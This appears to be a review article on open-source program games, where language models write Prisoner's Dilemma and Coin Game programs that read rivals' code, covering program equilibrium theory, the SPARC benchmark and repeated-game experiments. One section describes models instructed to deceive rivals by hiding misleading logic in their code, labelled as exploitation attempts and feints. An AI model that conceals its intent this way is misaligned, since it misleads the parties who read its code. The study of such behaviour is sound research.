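# Language model agents that write and revise programs in open-source games

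## Games played by programs that can read each other

In an open-source game, also called a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other programs' source code as input and then makes its player's move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to papers by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s; Moshe Tennenholtz gave it its usual form in 2004. The idea is attractive because a readable program is a visible commitment, and such commitments can sustain cooperation in games where players would otherwise betray each other. The model also fits other rules that people can inspect before they deal with one another, such as smart contracts or a company's bylaws.

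Until recently, people wrote such programs by hand, mostly to prove theorems about them. Large language models can also write code, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs, play them against each other and rewrite them over many rounds. It is an empirical question what kind of program this process produces. The programs might cooperate under certain conditions, exploit their rivals, or work against one particular opponent and fail against any other.

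### The games underneath

The programs have to play something, and that underlying game is the base game. Most of the work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, the points come out as follows (yours first, then your rival's):

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
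| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which lasts a single round. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

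The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma repeats this game for a number of rounds, ten in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, and each move can depend on earlier ones. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s, but its success depended on which strategies it faced. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a tournament with every strategy in a library that now holds more than 250, reports that tit-for-tat did not win. The highest-placed strategy from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th, and almost all of the fifteen above it were produced by reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward.

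A known last round also gives a player a reason to defect. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, instead of 30 for cooperating throughout. The tit-for-tat player can't retaliate because there is no eleventh round, and ends up with 27.

The Coin Game sets the same conflict on a grid whose edges wrap around, where a red player and a blue player move simultaneously. The grid always holds one red and one blue coin, and a collected coin immediately reappears on a random square. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour. If both take coins of either colour at the same rate, and half of what each takes belongs to the other, the gains and losses cancel and both finish near zero. Programs for this game also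 need to calculate distances and predict the other player's next move, and there is no well-known strategy to copy.

### Program equilibrium

Let uᵢ(a, b) be the payoff of player i in the base game when player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b. In the program game each player picks a program from some set Σ. Write run(p, q) for the move that program p makes after reading the source of q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player i receives

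Uᵢ(p, q) = uᵢ(run(p, q), run(q, p)).

A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing only their own program:

U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every p in Σ, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every q in Σ.

This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium with programs in place of moves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also requires every program in Σ to halt when it reads any other, because a program that never halts never makes a move. The definition is the same for an iterated base game, except that the programs produce sequences of moves and the payoffs add up over the rounds.

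The simplest cooperative case is Tennenholtz's program known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the rival's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 points each. If one player instead submits a program with different text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator earns 1 point for defecting or 0 for cooperating. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium in a one-shot dilemma where players choose only plain moves. It can be one here because changing a program also changes the rival's move in the same round.

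Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game carries over to the program game. In the dilemma, for example, DefectBot ignores its input and always defects. No program can earn more than 1 against it, so two DefectBots are in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a broader result, known as a folk theorem. Any pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if the players can reach it by choosing independently and each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile rival, which is 1 point in this dilemma. Some of these equilibria let one player exploit the other. For example, if player 2 always cooperates while player 1 defects half of the time, the average payoffs are 4 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. If both programs respond to any deviation from this arrangement by defecting, player 2 cannot gain by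 deviating, since that would earn at most 1 point.

The existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium players will reach. A player who faces DefectBot gains nothing by switching to CliqueBot, because both programs still defect and both players still earn 1. The switch raises the player's payoff only if the rival has submitted exactly the same text.

### Copies, simulations and proofs

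CliqueBot is fragile because it depends on the exact text of its rival's code. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version. The two programs would defect against each other, although their writers wanted the same thing. Renaming a single variable is enough to cause this. Theorists have therefore looked for programs that respond to what a rival does rather than how its code is written.

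The direct way to learn what a program will do is to run it. A program could simulate its rival and copy the result, but two such programs never finish, because A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops this regress with a small random chance of unconditional cooperation. The program, εGroundedFairBot, fits in four lines:

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(rival):
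    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return rival(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain averages about 1/ε levels, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The program at the last level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the top, where both programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move, except that here the rounds are simulated.

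Whether deviation pays against this program takes a short calculation. Let the deviator's program cooperate against εGroundedFairBot with probability x. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, because it samples the deviator's behaviour in a separate run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the deviator can expect

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

Pure defection (x = 0) yields a payoff of 1 + 4ε, and full cooperation (x = 1) yields 3. If ε is at most one third, the payoff rises as x increases from 0 to 1, so the highest possible payoff is 3.

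Simulation is easy to program and works even on code that nobody can interpret. But it can take a long time to run, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out. It also works poorly with larger groups. Cooper and colleagues note that in a three-player game, a naive version of the program would start nearly two new simulations, on average, inside each one, so the process might never end.

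A program can also look for a proof about its rival. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies an agent called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. DupocBot(k) checks whether each string of up to k characters is a valid formal proof that the rival will cooperate with DupocBot(k). It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. Everything provable in a sound proof system is true, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, and no rival can exploit it.

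The length bound k limits what a program can prove about its opponent. A program that only searches for proofs of up to ten characters cannot prove even that DefectBot defects, because that proof is longer than ten characters, so it plays its default move.

Critch and colleagues show that two DupocBots cooperate with each other when k is large enough. One might expect both to defect, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems circular. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and the conditional follows from the code because DupocBot is programmed to cooperate when it finds that proof. Critch and colleagues need a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but the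 idea is the same.

DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own if there is a short enough proof that they will cooperate with it. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network.

The next table shows the payoff each program on the left gets against each program at the top in the one-shot game, with a large k. CooperateBot always cooperates.

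| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the table, DupocBot earns only 3 against CooperateBot, where a defector would earn 5. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, discusses ways to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot. In the last column, CooperateBot and DupocBot earn the same payoff against DupocBot, so a player who meets only DupocBots has no reason to keep the condition in the code. DefectBot can then exploit players who drop it.

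### Before language models

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with visible source code on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Each entrant wrote a Scheme function that received the rival's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). It played one round against every other entry. The top three of the 21 entries, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the rival's code and moved at random, with the winner biased towards defecting. Much of that ranking was luck, since even three entries that always cooperated got different scores (24, 26 and 28). When a commenter ran the tournament another hundred times, the highest average score (37.08) went to a program that cooperated with simple cooperators and otherwise slept for nine seconds before defecting, so that rivals that tried to simulate it risked running out of time. A program designed to mirror its rivals,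 after checking whether they could reproduce their own code properly, came second with 36.15, but in this field it defected against everybody. Participants thought that people who wrote elaborate entries had prepared for other elaborate entries but faced many trivial ones.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) replaced human authors with learning algorithms. Two learners repeatedly played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their parameters after each game. Each could predict how the other would respond to it, but had to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand, which ends the regress just as ε does. Naive learners, which adjusted their parameters only to raise their own payoff, ended in mutual defection. Even when Hutter started them close to εGroundedFairBot, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Unconditional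 cooperation earns a slightly higher payoff against an almost fair rival, and a learner that drifts toward it gives the other less reason to reward cooperation. Learners using the LOLA and SOS algorithms, which anticipate the rival's next adjustment and try to influence it, reliably reached mutual cooperation, and almost always did so when they assumed that the rival's learning steps were about three times their actual size. Only the naive learners failed to converge to cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as evidence that transparent learners in general do not. In the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the benefit of LOLA and SOS largely disappeared. With simplified versions of these algorithms and large assumed steps, both players often drove straight on, which is the worst result for each.

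### The cycle of a meta-round

A language model that writes programs for such a game does not adjust parameters in small steps. It reads, plans and writes a new program. One pass through this process is a meta-round, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up it goes like this:

1. The model receives a prompt with the rules, its goal, the record of all earlier meta-rounds and the rival's program from the previous meta-round (in the first one there is none).
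2. It writes a strategy in plain English. A further prompt asks it to turn that strategy into a Python function.
3. Each function receives its own source code and the rival's current source code.
4. The functions play the base game, for instance ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. At every move they have the history of play and both source texts at hand.
5. The scores and both programs go into the record, and the cycle returns to step 1.

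This cycle includes two kinds of code reading. In run-time reading (steps 3 and 4), the submitted program can examine the rival's current code while it plays. In between-round reading (step 1), the language model examines the rival's code from the previous round before writing its next program.

CliqueBot, εGroundedFairBot and DupocBot all depend on run-time reading because they must respond to a changed program in the same game. If models could read each other's programs only between meta-rounds, a model that switched to DefectBot could collect the gains for a whole meta-round before its rival read the new code, except for any that a tit-for-tat-like program won back during play. This would resemble an iterated game in which each move is an entire program, and cooperation would depend on the prospect of more meta-rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives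 both the current meta-round number and the total, which reveals when no more will follow, while their Coin Game prompt gives only the current number.

The language model is also the more capable of the two readers, because it can follow the logic of a program it has never seen. A short Python function has to rely on simpler methods. The prompts suggest parsing the rival's text with Python's `ast` module, which breaks code into a tree of its parts but is much less powerful than DupocBot's proofs. A program that doesn't inspect code may still be based entirely on the rival's source, because the model read that source before writing the program.

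### Telling the outcomes apart

Two programs that each earn 3 points a round when they play each other might be tit-for-tat players, CliqueBots or CooperateBots. An experimenter cannot tell which from the scores of that match alone, and has to run further matches against chosen opponents to find out.

A program is a conditional cooperator if it cooperates with rivals whose code or past moves meet some condition and defects against others. In the iterated game a reasonable test is to run it once against tit-for-tat and once against DefectBot. A program that responds to past moves will keep cooperating with tit-for-tat and soon stop cooperating with DefectBot, whereas CooperateBot never stops. A program like CliqueBot would fail this test, so it also needs a match against a copy of itself. To find out whether the condition concerns code or moves, the experimenter can keep the rival's behaviour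 the same and change its text, say by renaming the variables or adding a comment. If the program now plays differently, it was reacting to the text. (With programs that use random numbers this takes many repetitions.)

Exploitation means earning more than mutual cooperation yields, at the expense of a rival that cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program has exploited its rival if it averages more than 3 points a round. Only the payoff of 5 exceeds 3, so the rival must have cooperated at least once while the program defected. The two players never earn more than 6 points together in a round, so the rival must have averaged less than 3. Defecting against tit-for-tat only in the last of ten rounds earns 32 points, which already counts as exploitation by this measure, so the size of the excess is also worth reporting.

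The Coin Game has no such fixed benchmark, because the number of coins a player collects depends on the board and on how well the program moves. The benchmark has to come from a match between two competent programs that collect only their own colour. It also helps to distinguish attempted exploitation from successful exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, read the plans and the code and label some programs as exploitation attempts. These labels describe what a program seems built to do, so the scores are still needed to determine whether the rival lost anything.

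Opponent-specific code does well against the rival its author had in mind and poorly against unfamiliar ones. To test for it, an experimenter freezes the program, so that the model cannot revise it, and plays it against rivals the model has never seen. A lower score may only mean that the new rivals are tougher, so the experimenter also runs a second program, written without knowledge of the original rival, against all the same opponents. If the frozen program scores higher than the second program against the original rival but lower against the new ones, its advantage was specific to the original rival.

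One program can meet more than one of these descriptions. CliqueBot is a conditional cooperator, but it earns only 1 point against DupocBot or a CliqueBot with different wording, so it is about as opponent-specific as a cooperator can be. A program that exploits a flaw in one rival's code may gain nothing against other programs, or many of them may share the flaw, and only the matches against newcomers will show which is true.

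## How well language models read strategy code and write programs that depend on it

To reply well to a rival's program, a language model has to work out what that program does. The program it submits may have to check the rival's current code during play, without the model's help. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran one experiment on how well models predict what strategy code does and a smaller one on programs meant to respond to a rival's code.

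### The SPARC benchmark

SPARC, short for Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation, consists of 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, all from Axelrod, a public Python library of such strategies. The programs range from 23 to 278 lines and average about 76. Of these, 154 are deterministic and 85 are stochastic, meaning they use random numbers.

The model receives one program's source code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. To get the correct answers, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every program for ten rounds against the library's unconditional cooperator and labelled it cooperative only if all ten of its moves were C. Tit-for-tat counts as cooperative, but a program that cooperates for five rounds and then defects once to test its rival does not. A model's score is the percentage of programs it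 classifies correctly.

Most models received two kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step, and a second prompt then asked for the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 received only the zero-shot prompt, because they are built to reason before they answer.

A class name such as `TitForTat` reveals how a program plays to anyone who already knows the strategy, so the benchmark has two altered versions. In the masked version, the programs have no comments and their classes have meaningless names. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with arbitrary strings. Both versions keep the original logic. About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained traces of the strategy's original name.

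### What the models scored

The models date from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. Kimi K2 wrote the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote those in their similarity experiment.

| Model and prompt | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, zero-shot | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
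| Kimi K2, zero-shot | 80.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K2, chain-of-thought | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, zero-shot | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain-of-thought | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Small, zero-shot | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Small, chain-of-thought | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Written reasoning made the largest difference. Across the ten models that answered with and without it, the average score on the original programs rose from 64.7% to 82.5%, and Mistral Small's score almost doubled. This is probably because following a program through ten rounds takes many intermediate steps, which a model can't write out in a one-word answer.

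Masking class names hardly affected accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, the same ten models averaged 82.2% on the masked programs, and o4-mini's scores on the original and masked versions differed by one program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, but it lowered the ten-model average to 76.3%, about a third more errors than on the original code. All ten models lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 13.3 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. So the best models can mostly do without meaningful names, but some of the weaker ones depend on them.

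The models were also significantly less accurate on stochastic programs. Some of these errors may come from the labels. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe running each program for ten rounds and don't mention repeating the run. A program that defects at random 7% of the time will cooperate in all ten rounds in 48% of runs. If its label comes from one run, even a perfect reader would predict it correctly little more than half the time. The highest achievable score may therefore be somewhat below 100%.

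### Comparison with a constant guess

A score of 87.6% is impressive if half of the programs are cooperative, but much less so if 80% are, because a model could then score 80% by always answering "yes". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report the share of cooperative programs, which could easily be found by counting the labels.

Without that number, we know only that always giving the more common of the two answers is right at least half of the time. If this constant guess is right for 60% of programs, it makes 40 errors per hundred, while o4-mini makes about 12, or 69% fewer. If the guess is right for 80%, o4-mini makes only 38% fewer errors, and Mistral Small with step-by-step reasoning does slightly worse than the guess.

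Mistral Small's zero-shot score of 40.2% is lower than it would have got by always giving the more common answer, which scores at least 50% whatever share of the programs is cooperative. The model may have given nearly the same answer to every program and picked the less common one. If it had always answered "no", for example, 59.8% of the programs would be cooperative. Checking this explanation would take separate scores for the cooperative and uncooperative programs, because the total score combines them.

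### What one opponent can reveal

A program's ten moves can depend on the rival's first nine, which can be any of 512 sequences of C and D. The SPARC label covers only the sequence in which the rival always cooperates, so programs that behave very differently against the other sequences can get the same label. The next table shows how often four programs cooperate in ten rounds. Grim trigger cooperates until the rival defects, and defects from then on.

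| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against DefectBot | Against a rival that defects only in round 2 | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| CliqueBot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

CooperateBot, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would all get the label "cooperative". CliqueBot would count as uncooperative, although it always cooperates with its own copy.

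Other researchers measure these traits separately. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, calls a player nice if it is not the first to defect, and scores retaliation and forgiveness separately. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) varies the provocation by changing the opponent. Games against an unconditional cooperator show how often a player defects without provocation, games against an unconditional defector show how easily others can exploit the player, and games against a random player show whether it retaliates and forgives. The SPARC label is close to niceness but covers only the first ten rounds.

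In slides on their paper, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner answer the question "Can AIs reason about strategic code?" with "Yes!". They also conclude in the paper that a model able to tell whether a rival's code is conditionally cooperative can then decide to reciprocate. But SPARC doesn't test whether a model can recognise conditional cooperation. A model could get every answer right without being able to tell CooperateBot from tit-for-tat. The difference matters for its reply, because constant defection over ten rounds earns 50 points against CooperateBot but only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation earns 30.

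SPARC is even less informative about programs that read code, because its strategies come from a library for ordinary tournaments, where players respond to each other's moves. CliqueBot and DupocBot choose their moves based on the opponent's source code, so a model has to consider the opponent's program as well to predict what they will do. A suitable benchmark would show the model pairs of programs and have it predict how each plays against the other.

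### Programs the models may already know

The models may have seen many of these strategies during training, along with documentation and articles that explain how they behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this as a limitation, though they are discussing the programs that models write. In SPARC, masking removes the most obvious cue to a strategy's identity. Obfuscation removes more, but it leaves the order of the conditions and any unusual numbers in the code, and a model might recognise a strategy from those.

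The lower scores on obfuscated code could mean that the models had relied on memory, or simply that code without meaningful names is harder to follow, as it is for people. New, unpublished programs would be a better test of whether the models rely on memory.

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, ran a test of this kind on neural networks instead of source code, using a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each network has 1,218 weights, reads the rival's previous move and outputs its own. Most networks implement a small state machine, which is a list of states with a move for each and rules for switching between them. Tit-for-tat, for instance, needs two states. DeepSeek saw the weights but couldn't run the network.

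In one task the model had to give the network's move after each of 15 histories, which were the empty history and every sequence of up to three rival moves. It got all 15 moves right in 34 of 36 replies, while random guessing would do so about once in 32,768 attempts. Some of the networks implemented randomly generated machines that have no name and appear in no textbook. The model got every move right in 10 of the 12 replies on these machines. In the other two it listed the correct moves but shifted them all by one position.

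In a second task the model had to reconstruct the whole state machine. Crayton compared its answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. The model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a prediction about one opponent, because a machine that matched the network only against cooperators would have failed.

The results do not transfer directly to SPARC. A network with a few states is simpler than many Python classes, the samples are small, and Crayton tested only one model. The networks also cannot read a rival's source code, so this experiment too covers only responses to moves. Still, it makes memorisation a less likely explanation when models read strategies well, and it suggests that SPARC's 2025 scores understate what newer models can do.

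The model often failed to repair a strategy even when it could read one correctly. When Crayton changed one output of a good network and asked for a repair, the model found the fault in 5 of 18 replies and restored the best possible performance in 4. The change affected two weights, but the model typically altered only one. Describing the fault more clearly in the prompt led to larger patches but not to more successful repairs.

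### When the model itself applies the condition

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closer to conditioning on a rival's text. It replaces programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it, and the decision can depend on what the recipient's document says about the recipient's behaviour. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's rule.

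Nine strategies gave 81 ordered pairs, counting each strategy against itself. Claude Opus 4.6 decided all the pairs first. GPT-5.6 Sol then agreed with it on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. A safety filter blocked eight of Fable's decisions, so a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, made those. The decisions depended on the recipient's text. In Opus 4.6's decisions, all seven conditional strategies took everything when the recipient was the strategy that never shares. One of the seven, Mirror, shares only with recipients that would share with it, and it split the sum with every other recipient.

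The models disagreed about borderline rules, such as whether a strategy that shares with apparently kind players counts as supporting exploiters. High agreement doesn't prove that the other decisions were correct, because there is no program to run as a check and the models could all misread a document in the same way. Some cases also have more than one correct answer. When Mirror meets its copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, and the models chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model that decides, not to the strategy.

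Glass suggests that a competitor today would submit a program that sends the rival's source code to an AI agent and acts on the summary. A language model would then read the code at the moment of decision, whereas a short Python function does so in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. Their rules prevent programs from calling an AI agent, since they cannot import modules and may use only the tools provided.

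### Writing programs that look for similarity

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used DeepSeek-V3-0324, a version from March 2025, for their experiment on similarity-based cooperators. They prompted the model to write a program that analyses its rival's source code with simple text tools and cooperates if the two programs are similar enough. In each of ten runs, two instances of the model independently wrote a program, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

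The idea is a looser form of CliqueBot. Duclaux and colleagues describe a theoretical version in which a program receives a single number for its similarity to the rival and bases its move on it. DeepSeek-V3's programs had to work out the similarity themselves.

The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two programs making 20 moves each in ten runs produce 400 moves, so the published figures allow a fuller breakdown:

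| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| After both cooperated in the previous round | 305 | 1 |
| In the first round, or after at least one defected | 37 | 57 |
| All moves | 342 | 58 |

Independently written programs thus cooperated most of the time, whereas two CliqueBots whose code was worded differently would have defected throughout. But the figure of 305 out of 306 is not evidence that the programs cooperated because of each other's code, since two tit-for-tat programs or two CooperateBots would also have cooperated in every such case.

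Tit-for-tat is a likely explanation because the prompt recommended considering cooperation at the start and named tit-for-tat as a possible fallback if the code analysis was inconclusive. The suggested analysis would often have been inconclusive. One tip was to count the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the rival's program, but programs had to return the letters "C" and "D", so a valid program might contain neither word. If both programs followed the tip, each might find the two words only in the other's counting code.

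Not every program can have played plain tit-for-tat, however, because at least one must have defected in the first round. If both programs open with cooperation, the first defection in their match has to follow a round of mutual cooperation. A defection followed mutual cooperation only once in all ten runs, and that match can contain at most 37 defections (one in round 2 and two in each of the remaining 18 rounds). At least 21 of the 58 defections must therefore come from matches in which a program defected on its first move.

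The first round has no history, so this defection was either built in, random or a response to the rival's text. If it was a response to the text, the program was conditioning on code, but not necessarily on similarity. The prompt's list of fallbacks also included defecting when unsure, so a program might have defected in the first round only because it recognised nothing in the rival's source.

More detailed statistics on the moves would only partly help. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) describes a strategy by how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report this rate only for mutual cooperation. The rate after a rival defects would distinguish CooperateBot from tit-for-tat. But each program faced the same rival source code throughout a match, so none of the four rates can show whether it was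 responding to its rival's moves or code.

Another limitation is that every program played only against other programs written by the same model under the same instructions. None of them faced DefectBot or a cooperative program written in a very different style. A similarity-based cooperator is also supposed to refuse to cooperate with dissimilar code, and the experiment couldn't show whether these programs would.

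A direct test would separate the rival's source code from its behaviour. The experimenter could have a program play against tit-for-tat but give it the source code of DefectBot, then have it play against DefectBot with the source code of tit-for-tat. Any change from its play with the correct source would be a response to the text. Replacing the source with an empty text would show whether the program depends on the source at all.

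DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.3% on the original SPARC programs when it could reason step by step, but its submitted programs could only search for keywords and compare text during play. In repeated games, the model can also use its own understanding when it writes the next program between meta-rounds.

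## Revising a program round after round against one rival

In the main two-player experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two instances of Kimi K2 write programs against each other for ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Each instance followed one of three instructions, so there were six pairings, including those where both followed the same one. With ten runs per pairing, the experiment produced 1,200 programs for each base game.

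The number of independent observations is much smaller, because every program after the first meta-round builds on earlier ones from the same run. Ten runs can also miss some behaviours entirely. A behaviour that occurs in a quarter of all runs has about a 6% chance of appearing in none of the ten. A larger sample would have been cheap, since all the paper's experiments together cost less than $50.

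Kimi K2 also wrote the programs for both sides. The two instances had the same training, so they probably tend to write similar strategies from the start. Any cooperation between their programs may be due to that similarity, and programs by two different models might cooperate less.

### From a written plan to a program

The planning prompt gives the model the role of a game theorist designing "a winning strategy" and instructs it to analyse the rival's previous program and then describe its own strategy in plain English. A second prompt contains this plan and the technical requirements for the Python function, but not the rival's code, so the plan has to include any information about the rival that the model needs to write the function.

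The model and its program have access to different information:

| | The model, while planning | The program, while playing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's code | From the previous meta-round | Current |
| Own code | Earlier versions, in the record | Current |
| History | Record of all earlier meta-rounds | Moves in the current match |
| Rival's written plan | No | No |

The program stores nothing from earlier matches, so the model has to write whatever it has learned into the new code. The model's weights don't change. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which develops a related method, describes this approach as relying mainly on the model's inherent reasoning through prompting. The procedure has no step for testing a draft against the rival's last program, so if the model has misread that program, the mistake only shows in the next match.

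Both models revise at the same time, so a program written in response to the rival's last one plays against the rival's next one, which may work quite differently.

### The three instructions

All three instructions first tell the model to maximise its final score. The score-maximising instruction also tells it to be efficient and strategic, improve its own score and defend that score against attempts to reduce it. The cooperative instruction tells the model to find the most cooperative way to score highly. It forbids manipulating, deceiving or harming the rival, but lets the model defend itself against exploitation.

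The deceptive instruction tells the model that it may mislead its rival whenever this benefits it, and that the rival will see its code in later rounds. To hide something, the model is supposed to explain the deception in its plan and have the developer (the same model, answering the second prompt) implement it without revealing it in the code.

Only the deceptive instruction explicitly states that the rival will read the model's code, although a model given another instruction could infer this from receiving the rival's code. Some of the differences between the programs might therefore come from this reminder rather than from the permission to deceive.

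"Final score" is also ambiguous, and could mean the score in the current match or the total over all ten meta-rounds. Defecting at the end of a match makes more sense if only that match counts. The words "winning strategy" could also encourage defection, because tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match.

### Measuring the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how complicated each program was and how much it used its rival's code. A hypothetical program might play tit-for-tat but defect in the tenth round if its rival's code contains a test for the tenth round. This check makes the program slightly more complicated and makes a small use of the rival's code.

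```
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    suspicious = "len(my_history) == 9" in opponent_program_code
    if suspicious and len(my_history) == 9:
        return "D"
    if not opp_history:
        return "C"
    return opp_history[-1]
```

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. It starts at 1 and rises by one for each `if` and, in the version the researchers' software calculates, for each `and`. The program above scores 4. Without the check for suspicious code, it would be plain tit-for-tat and score 2.

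Halstead effort estimates how hard a program is to understand. It depends on operators, such as `+` or `==`, and on operands, which are the values they work on. If a program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, which occur N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

effort = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).

The expression `x + x * y` has two operators, each used once, and two operands that occur three times in total. Its effort is 1 × 1.5 × 5 × 2 = 15. Effort is useful mainly for comparing programs.

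To measure run-time reading, the researchers used taint analysis, which follows a piece of data through a program. They marked the input that holds the rival's code and traced where its information went. In the example, it goes into the variable `suspicious` and from there into an `if` statement, so it can affect the program's move. The researchers turned these traces into the Opponent Script Access Score, which is high if a program uses its rival's code a lot during play. The paper doesn't give the formula for the score.

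A program can score high without learning anything useful. In one Coin Game run, a model with the deceptive instruction analysed its rival's program from meta-round 8. The model concluded that the program checked its opponent's code only for use of the board's wrap-around edges, which the model called "a meaningless flag". Taint analysis would still count this check as access to the opponent's code.

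For a description of the strategies, the researchers turned to GPT-4o. From the second meta-round on, it compared each new plan and program with the rival's plan and program from the previous meta-round. It gave a yes-or-no answer for each of five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independent development | No reaction to the rival's previous program |
| Direct imitation | Copies core logic from that program |
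| Countermeasure | Defends against that program |
| Exploitation attempt | Tries to use a weakness in that program |
| Feint | Seems designed mainly to mislead the rival |

Agents told to cooperate mostly wrote countermeasures, and they accounted for most of the imitation. Agents told to deceive made the most exploitation attempts, while those told to maximise their score mixed attack and defence. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude in their slides that the mechanisms are "steerable by objectives".

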